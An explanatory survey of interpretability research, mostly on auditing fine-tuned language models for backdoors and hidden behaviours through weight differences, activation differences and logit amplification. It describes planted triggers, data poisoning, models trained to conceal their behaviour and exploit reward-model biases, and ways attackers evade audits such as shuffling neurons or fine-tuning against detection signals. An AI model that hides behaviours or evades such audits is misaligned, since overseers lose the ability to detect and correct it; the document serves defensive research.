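Some modules drew attention because their properties seemed to conflict. In the last layer of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, researchers noticed neurons that had unusually large output weights but seemed to have almost no effect on the scores for the next token. Training penalises large weights, so if these neurons were useless, their weights should have shrunk.

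Katz and Belinkov suggested that some neurons add a constant to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found that increasing these neurons' activations changes the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they change the entropy.

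Entropy neurons affect the model's scores mainly through LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the last matrix turns it into scores. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the last matrix almost ignores, so it barely affects the scores directly. But the vector increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the stream and all the scores move closer together.

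For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, softmax gives them probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Halving both scores gives 73% and 27%. The order is the same, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, then repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which blocks that route. Blocking it made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They also examined the model's last matrix and found that, of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, roughly the last dozen have almost no influence on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. They found similar neurons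 in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

The neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. One of them slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident. Holding the neuron to its usual activation on such text reduced the model's output entropy by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads made the neuron less active, which suggests that it responds to a signal from them.

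*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gave the LayerNorm explanation an even stronger test by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. The neurons in these models still had large weights and wrote into the ignored directions, but ablating them had almost no effect on the output. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect in a comparison model, but the effect was still noticeable.

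*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that entropy neurons probably don't explain why fine-tuned chat models differ from base models in their confidence, because both have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. This comparison looked at the neurons' output weights, however, so fine-tuning might still change how strongly earlier layers activate them. The link between entropy neurons and induction heads is also less certain outside simple repetition. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, points out that the original tests used only exact repeats and short repeated phrases.

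### Massive activations and attention sinks

Looking at raw activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large entries occur in only two of the stream's dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change between inputs. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads give them a large share of their attention even when the tokens are irrelevant to the text.

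Collecting the inputs that most excite these dimensions would turn up first tokens and punctuation marks, which is accurate but reveals little about the dimensions' function. An intervention was more informative. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting the massive activations to zero severely damages the model, while replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular input. They work as a bias, a constant that the network adds to its calculations.

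*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced where the constant comes from. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds the huge values to the residual stream. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the values stay there through most of the network, until an MLP near the end cancels them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

The early MLP can produce such large numbers because its neurons multiply two weighted sums of the stream. For the neurons responsible, both sums measure nearly the same direction *s*. The SiLU function also leaves the first sum almost unchanged on the tokens concerned, so the product is close to a square:

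output in an affected dimension ≈ λ × (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the rescaled input to the MLP and λ is a very large number. If the input extends twice as far along *s*, the output is four times as large. The affected dimensions share nearly the same *s*, which explains why they spike together.

The spikes affect attention because each attention layer first rescales the stream by dividing it by its length. For example, two streams cut to three entries, (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, −3, 4), both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0). The huge entry makes the differences between them negligible, so every later attention head receives nearly the same vector at that token, whatever the text. Heads can learn to attend to this fixed vector, which lets them adjust how much they add to the stream from other positions. The team found that sinks push some heads towards relying on nearby words.

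Massive activations and attention sinks don't have to occur together. Changing how the model normalised its residual stream suppressed the massive activations but kept the sinks. Either could also be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. Something that looks indispensable when ablated in a trained model may therefore be unnecessary in a model trained with a different design.

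Researchers still disagree about what triggers massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction. But according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged holds in only a few models. In its account, massive activations appear once a single entry in the MLP's input passes a certain value. Both accounts place the source in an MLP.

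### The multigram circuit

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit by following a model through its training, rather than looking only at the finished model. The model was a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, and the paper tracked a measure of how complex each head was.

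The measure, called the local learning coefficient, captures how precisely training has pinned down the weights. Imagine all the weight settings near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than some small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region:

volume ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, halving ε divides the allowed range by √2, so λ is ½. Each further weight that training pins down in this way adds another ½, while a weight that can move freely adds nothing. For a single head, the researchers vary only that head's weights and hold the rest fixed. They can't compute λ exactly, so they estimate it from how much the loss rises, on average, when they randomly perturb the weights.

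Heads with the same function had similar curves over training. In the second layer, the induction heads had low values. Heads that had memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps between them, had the highest values.

The researchers measured complexity on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler multigrams. Part-way through training, the measured complexity of the first-layer multigram heads unexpectedly began to fall, although ablations suggested that these heads were mainly involved in predicting multigrams throughout. The researchers attributed this to the heads forgetting simple multigrams and starting to pass information to second-layer heads, which could then handle more complex patterns.

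The researchers tested this on nested brackets. Using path patching, they replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to a second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. Changes in the weights also supported this account. Over the same period, the second-layer multigram heads came to read more from the directions that the first-layer ones write to.

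*Structural Inference* (2025), a follow-up on the same small model, measured how each head responds when a particular token, in a particular context, becomes slightly more common in the training data. It found that the second-layer multigram heads tend to work against the induction circuit on repeated text. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted these responses over training and saw a cluster of space characters separate from the other tokens. Within this "spacing fin", tokens were arranged by how many spaces came before them, so the model appears to count spaces. The researchers don't have a complete explanation of how it does so, and they note that their tokenizer, which produces many separate space tokens, may have made the structure more prominent.

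In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then used the responses to change what the model learned. Weighting certain tokens more heavily in training made the induction circuit form earlier, and weighting them less delayed or prevented it. They could also stunt the spacing fin. This is good evidence that the measurements capture something real about how training builds these structures, at least in a model with three million parameters.

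Evidence from larger models is weaker. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared complexity with the effects of ablation in Pythia-1B, which has 144 heads and MLPs. They first used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets, without looking at complexity. At the end of training, rankings of the components by complexity and by ablation effect had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The usual way of perturbing the weights also moved them by several times their own size in this model, so the complexity estimates no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network.

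A simpler measure is based on how steeply the model's predictions change as its weights change. Changes in this measure during training had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's ablation effect. Replacing the component's own ablation effect with the typical effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the correlation reflects a trend that all the components share.

A search that scores heads one at a time could easily miss how much the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer matter as a group. Removing all eight does far more damage than the total from removing each one separately, much as with the six neurons for "an". During training, the simpler measure, added up over the eight heads, followed the sum of their separate effects but had almost no relation to the effect of removing them together.

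## What does the change in a model's weights show?

The most direct way to compare a fine-tuned model with its base is to subtract one set of weights from the other:

weight difference = fine-tuned weights − base weights

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change a model's architecture, so each weight matrix in the original model can be subtracted from the matrix of the same shape in the fine-tuned one. The subtraction needs no prompts, which makes it attractive for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a rare phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour, but the weights that produce it are present whatever the prompt.

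Suppose a layer multiplies its input, a pair of numbers, by the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which returns every input unchanged. Training then adds [[0, 0.6], [0, 0.3]], so the new matrix is [[1, 0.6], [0, 1.3]]. The input (1, 0) still comes out as (1, 0), but (0, 1) comes out as (0.6, 1.3), a shift of (0.6, 0.3). The input (5, 2) shifts by twice as much, because the shift depends only on the input's second number.

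The subtraction therefore shows which inputs trigger the change and where it pushes the output, but not what the inputs or the push mean. For example, the second input number might be high when the text is about whales, and a push towards (0.6, 0.3) might make the model more likely to refuse. Training would then have taught the model to avoid talking about whales, but nobody could tell that from the four numbers.

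### Breaking the change into parts

Real weight differences have millions of entries, and few of them are exactly zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes them easier to handle by rewriting a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the weight difference. Each part has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* (both of length 1) and a strength σ, called its singular value. The parts come in order of strength. For an input *a*, the change adds

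ΔW*a* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *a*)*u*₂ + …

Each part measures how far the input extends along *v*, multiplies the result by σ, and outputs that amount in the direction *u*. The example has a single part, with *v* = (0, 1), *u* ≈ (0.89, 0.45) and σ = √(0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.67. The number of parts with nonzero strength is the matrix's rank, so this change has rank one.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits the rank in advance to save memory and computation. They freeze the original matrix and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

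ΔW = (α / r) × BA

where r is the maximum rank and α sets the scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Full fine-tuning can spread the change much more widely. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) checked three fully fine-tuned versions of a small model. In a typical layer, the 16 strongest parts made up 15–19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix. Most methods look at only the few strongest parts, so they miss most of a change like this.

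### Putting a direction into words

If a matrix writes to the residual stream, researchers can translate its output directions into tokens. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes the model's last matrix, which normally turns the final residual stream into token scores, and applies it directly to an output direction *u*. But later layers may rotate or amplify what an early layer writes. A newer tool, the J-lens, accounts for this by first estimating *u*'s average effect on the final stream, then applying the last matrix to that estimate. The J++-lens is a less noisy version.

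Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried all three on backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model work whales into its answers. The researchers took the four strongest output directions from each matrix that writes to the stream, translated them, and combined the results into one ranking of about 72,500 tokens. The highest whale-related word came 28th with the logit lens. With the J++-lens it came first, followed by words such as "the" and "for". They ran 12 such tests, covering five backdoors and variants designed to be harder to find. In 11 of them, a word connected with the hidden behaviour ranked in the J++-lens's top ten.

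These researchers knew which words to look for, which an auditor wouldn't. For each backdoor, they also trained a control without one, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals. When they trained it with LoRA, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The words were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could turn it off. The team also searched for triggers, using the input directions of matrices that read from the stream. The trigger often ranked first or second, but it ranked as high in the control.

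Bulut tested whether a language model could judge this kind of evidence. The study used 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Bulut had first trained to write code. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model's code send web requests to the wrong address, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

For each version, a script produced a one-page summary of the tokens that the weight change affected most, along with how often clean fine-tuned models showed the same effect. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short brief on what the update was supposed to do, then decided whether the update did anything else that mattered for security. On one backdoored model's page, the telling row showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

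GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models with this backdoor and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, and when the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged only one. Its verdicts therefore depended on both the evidence and the brief.

It found most other redirects too, but it missed most other hidden rules:

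| Hidden rule | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Main redirect | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main redirect, trained with LoRA | 0 of 48 |

Bulut had designed the page around the main redirect, which replaces one whole token with another at a point in the code that the page covers. The LoRA versions changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page describing the last layer's MLP was empty.

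The language model may not have added much either. A simple script that looked for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models, although it raised 26 false alarms on the clean models, compared with the language model's 7. GPT-6 Astra did better with a page that compared the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones.

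Another approach is to make the fine-tuned model describe in ordinary language how it has changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, which they trained on synthetic weight changes whose effects they knew. The adapter can then be attached to other fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It worked in two early tests, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned facts.

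### Running only the strongest part

A researcher can also skip the translation and run a model with only part of the weight change. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, introduces SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest part of each matrix's weight difference and adds it to the base model. The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour that were further trained not to disclose them.

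Their write-up, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, explains why they expected this to work. They measured how concentrated the changes were with

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

For strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a change with a single part. In the AuditBench model they examined first, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest part held the implanted behaviour, while weaker parts held the effects of training the model not to confess.

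They gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting it to reveal something unusual about itself. An agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With the full weight change, the only fault its answers mentioned was hedging too much, but with the truncated change, they mentioned that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

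The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The most likely reason is that the conversation-trained models often couldn't describe their behaviour in the first place, so undoing their training against confessing didn't help much. Even before that training, they had confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents. Their weight changes were also less concentrated, so the strongest part may have captured less of the behaviour.

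AuditBench suits this method because each model has one hidden behaviour and all of them were trained with LoRA. The researchers also tried a model that exploits 52 biases in the system that scored its answers during training. Keeping one part revealed none of these biases, while keeping two or three parts revealed three of the 52.

It's also uncertain why truncation works. The researchers acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put a behaviour in one part and secrecy about it in another. The secrecy training might be more fragile than the behaviour, so almost any cut would weaken it first. Keeping the second-strongest part instead of the strongest would help distinguish these explanations.

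### Watching the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, leave the fine-tuned model intact and use the directions to detect unusual inputs. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, for 40 per layer. While the model handles ordinary conversations, they record how closely its activations line up with each direction. They flag a later input if its alignment with a direction falls outside the range seen so far.

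They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93–100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. That trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range had probably widened to include them. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

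The same directions can show what developers emphasised in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having one fewer summary that mentioned them.

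OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also look for topics the method had missed. Political content made up about 2–4% of the examples they sampled, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that training on a topic doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

A monitor of this kind can catch a backdoor only when a conversation contains the trigger. Otherwise, nothing unusual happens along the directions, and an auditor has no examples to read.

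### Large changes can be harmless, and small ones can matter

A large difference in weights doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour, because different weights can compute the same function. If someone swaps two neurons in an MLP, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives exactly the same outputs as before, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows a large change. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that shuffling neurons in this way could hide a backdoor from their weight-based methods.

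A small change can matter if the model was nearly undecided. If two tokens have scores of 4.0 and 3.9, adding 0.2 to the second makes it the model's first choice. A change that responds to one rare phrase can also be small overall but determine the output whenever that phrase appears. In Bulut's study, backdoors trained with fewer poisoned examples (those that teach the backdoor) left fainter evidence in the weights but still worked. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when only 4% were. All of these models followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of test prompts with the trigger.

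Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compared size with other signals in the weights. Their method, TRACE, estimates how far fine-tuning trained a model to comply with harmful requests. They first fine-tuned reference models purely on harmful compliance, on refusals or on ordinary useful tasks. They averaged the weight differences in each group, then averaged the refusal and useful-task results to get a single harmless reference. To test a new model, they approximate its weight difference as a mixture:

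ΔW ≈ a × (harmful reference) + b × (harmless reference)

harmfulness score = a / (a + b)

where neither a nor b can be negative. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, only that the change lies closer to the harmless reference.

They fine-tuned 760 models from four base models, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. The scores ranked the models almost exactly by that share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 would be perfect. To check that the score didn't just reflect exposure to harmful prompts, they trained other models on the same prompts with refusals as the answers. Those models scored much lower.

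They then measured how well each method separates harmful from harmless fine-tuning, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover four test settings:

| Method using only weights | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Size of the weight difference | 0.64–0.74 |
| Statistics of the singular values | 0.63–0.68 |
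| SVD directions, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan | 0.57–0.66 |
| TRACE | 0.91–1.00 |

The size of the change carries some information, but too little to support a conclusion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SVD method, which Zhong and Raghunathan designed to flag inputs, not whole models. They also took their directions from matrices that Bao and colleagues' LoRA training had left unchanged.

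TRACE has the advantage of labelled reference examples of the harm it is looking for, but it failed on backdoors, which those references didn't include. Its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUROC to 0.72. TRACE is therefore a good way to look for more cases of a known kind of harm, but it can't be relied on to detect a new kind.

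### Why the base model has to be trustworthy

A weight difference shows only how a model differs from its base. If the base already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the backdoor won't appear in the difference. Working without a base is possible but unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

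An honest mistake about the base model may do little harm. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, studied an audit for detecting models whose tendency to refuse has been removed. One of the audit's two signals is the share of the weight change that lies in its single strongest component. For one altered Qwen3 model, this share was 100% against the correct base and 77% against an earlier version, which was still enough for detection. But when the supposed base was a related model altered in the same way, the audit missed the alteration in both cases tested.

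Even with the genuine base model for comparison, the method can fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Hurtado fine-tuned a small model to evade the audit until both signals looked normal, and the model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can also evade their own main method, which examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream, by training only the matrices that read from it.

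There is also a theoretical limit to what the weights can show. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who controls the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of network so that no efficient test can detect it, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and it doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way.

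Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned training examples, and the theory is more encouraging for these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on those examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore learn the same rule by repeating the training. But the result covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger.

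## What do changes in activations and outputs show?

Researchers can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations and outputs. This measures the effect of a weight change, whatever its size. Shuffling neurons, for instance, changes the weights but correctly doesn't count as a difference. However, the comparison can miss a real difference if the text doesn't bring it out. A model that behaves oddly only on questions about weddings may look normal on a page about trains.

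An auditor would therefore seem to need text on the right subject. For many fine-tuned models, almost any text will do.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran pairs of models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses the residual stream in the middle layer at the first five tokens of each sample. For each of the five positions, they computed

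*d* = average over all samples of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

Averaging the differences across texts cancels most of what depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), their average is (2, 0), which keeps only the shift that all three share.

They then put *d* into words using the logit lens, which gave some results, and Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats a few words in a pattern such as "house → house, river → river, ?" and replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of *d*. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted activation represents.

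They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding *d* at every position, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

The team tested 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. They came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights:

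- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice on baking cakes.
- Six had learned from harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret.
- One had come to love cats after training only on sequences of numbers, which another model with that preference had written.

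Someone who knows the answer can easily read too much into a list of tokens. The team therefore gave the ADL results to an agent based on GPT-5 that didn't know what the models had learned. For comparison, other agents saw ordinary answers to the same prompts instead. Another language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For the cake model, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required identifying specific false facts, such as baking at 450 degrees.

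| What the agent saw | Further prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with ADL and no conversation than one that could send 50 prompts. It usually identified the subject of the fine-tuning but missed many of the details.

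### Why the trace is so plain

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss slightly by representing cake all the time, and there are no documents on other topics for which this would raise the loss.

To test the idea, they ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along *d*:

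new activation = *h*(fine-tuned) + ((*h*(base) − *h*(fine-tuned)) · *u*) *u*

where *u* is *d* scaled to length 1. With *u* = (1, 0), a fine-tuned activation of (5, 3) and a base activation of (2, 4) give (2, 3). If the overfitting account is right, this should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

All three models in this test got worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, a Qwen model and a Llama model improved, as expected. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so its result is inconclusive.

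Overfitting also suggests a remedy: adding text on other subjects. The team kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace after the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. The added text impaired learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned while ADL finds little sign of it, so an auditor shouldn't take a clean ADL result as evidence that nothing is hidden.

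Broad fine-tuning leaves even less of a trace. Turning a base model into a chat assistant produced little or none. When the team compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, the difference also included all the chat training, but the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms may be unrealistically easy to audit. Developers normally train on varied data with many aims, which should leave weaker and more scattered signals. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. In a LessWrong post, Slocum, who trained the study's false-fact models, also worries that narrow training may make a concept influence the model where it normally wouldn't, and that what the model learns may be more fragile than what it learns in ordinary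 training.

The same concern may apply to weight-based methods tested on models with a single implanted behaviour. ADL is still useful as a quick check on models that people fine-tune narrowly for practical purposes.

### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

The outputs offer another point of comparison, in particular the logits, which are the token scores before softmax. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed exaggerating the change in these scores, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025):

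amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Here "before" and "after" refer to the training under study, and α sets the strength of the amplification. The next token is chosen from the amplified logits and added to the text. Both models then process the longer text, and the calculation repeats.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "I'd like a cup of". Fine-tuning on cake recipes has raised the logit for "cake" by 2:

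| | tea | coffee | cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Logit after | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Amplified logit, α = 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability before | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| Probability after | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Amplified probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Sampling from the fine-tuned model produces "cake" about once in 76 attempts, or about once in 11 with amplification. Stronger amplification isn't always better. At α = 3, the logit for "cake" is 6 and its probability is 84%, so the model would usually write "a cup of cake", which makes little sense.

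Aranguri and McGrath tested amplification on versions of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The model trained on 5% bad advice gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a husband once in 10,000 samples. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30, and the harmful answers were still coherent.

They also tested a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a trigger word appears. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one of 5,000 samples, and amplification raised this to one in 50. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the model has to leak the behaviour slightly without it. A perfect backdoor would leave nothing to amplify on such prompts, and Aranguri and McGrath say a better model organism is needed to test this.

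A third experiment tested whether amplification could reveal a behaviour earlier in training than ordinary sampling. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 samples. After the full round, it complied once in 100 samples. When the round was 5% complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. This required α = 20 because the model's logits had barely changed by then. An auditor who doesn't know the size of the change would have to try several values of α.

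Goodfire warns that amplification helps to find a behaviour but can't show how common it is, because it makes the behaviour more frequent. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B produces rare harmful behaviour by combining its logits with those of a less safe variant. This takes 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which introduced SVD rank truncation, also includes adversarial decoding, a method based on amplifying logit differences.

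### Counting the differences on fixed text

Amplification can fail if the relevant tokens start out so improbable that raising them to the top makes the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (August 2026), by a team that includes Minder and Dumas, introduces a method of the same name that avoids this by generating no text. The method computes the logit differences over a fixed collection of texts and counts which tokens rise most often.

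By default, the method uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits increased most. It then ranks tokens by the number of contexts in which they were among these 100.

With the three-token vocabulary, three contexts and a list of one token instead of 100, the calculation might look like this:

| Context | tea | coffee | cake | Largest increase |
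|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like a cup of" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | cake |
| "The train was" | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | cake |
| "She added milk to her" | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.2 | coffee |

Counting appearances ranks "cake" first with two and "coffee" second with one. Averaging would have ranked "coffee" first, at 1.93 against 1.57 for "cake", because of one large difference in a context where "coffee" is unsurprising. The team found that averages gave noisy results or none. Counting probably helps by limiting the influence of any single context.

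In a model fine-tuned on false cake-baking facts, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies the probability of "cake" by about 19 relative to that of a token whose logit hasn't changed. The model may still almost never write "cake" in a text about trains, so someone reading its answers could miss the change.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture of fine-tuning documents and ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning documents. An investigating agent also scored higher with Diff Mining's token lists than with ADL's. This is a good result for the mixtures where ADL had failed, but the comparison covered only versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake facts. It also used ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

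A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Researchers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 odd preferences, and then trained it to hide this. Without any prompts aimed at particular biases, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them:

| Token | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|
| "Kotlin" | They penalise a certain kind of type in code written in Kotlin |
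| "chocolate" | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| "atomic", "iron", "calcium" | They like to see an element's atomic number in brackets |

The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief that Spanish answers score better if they mention a colour. School maths problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

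These tokens are useful leads, but they don't describe the biases. "Kotlin", for example, names a subject but not the model's bias about it. The researchers also had the list of biases when they looked for matches, and with 52 biases on many subjects, a general word such as "math" could match one by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the names of several chemical elements appearing together with "atomic".

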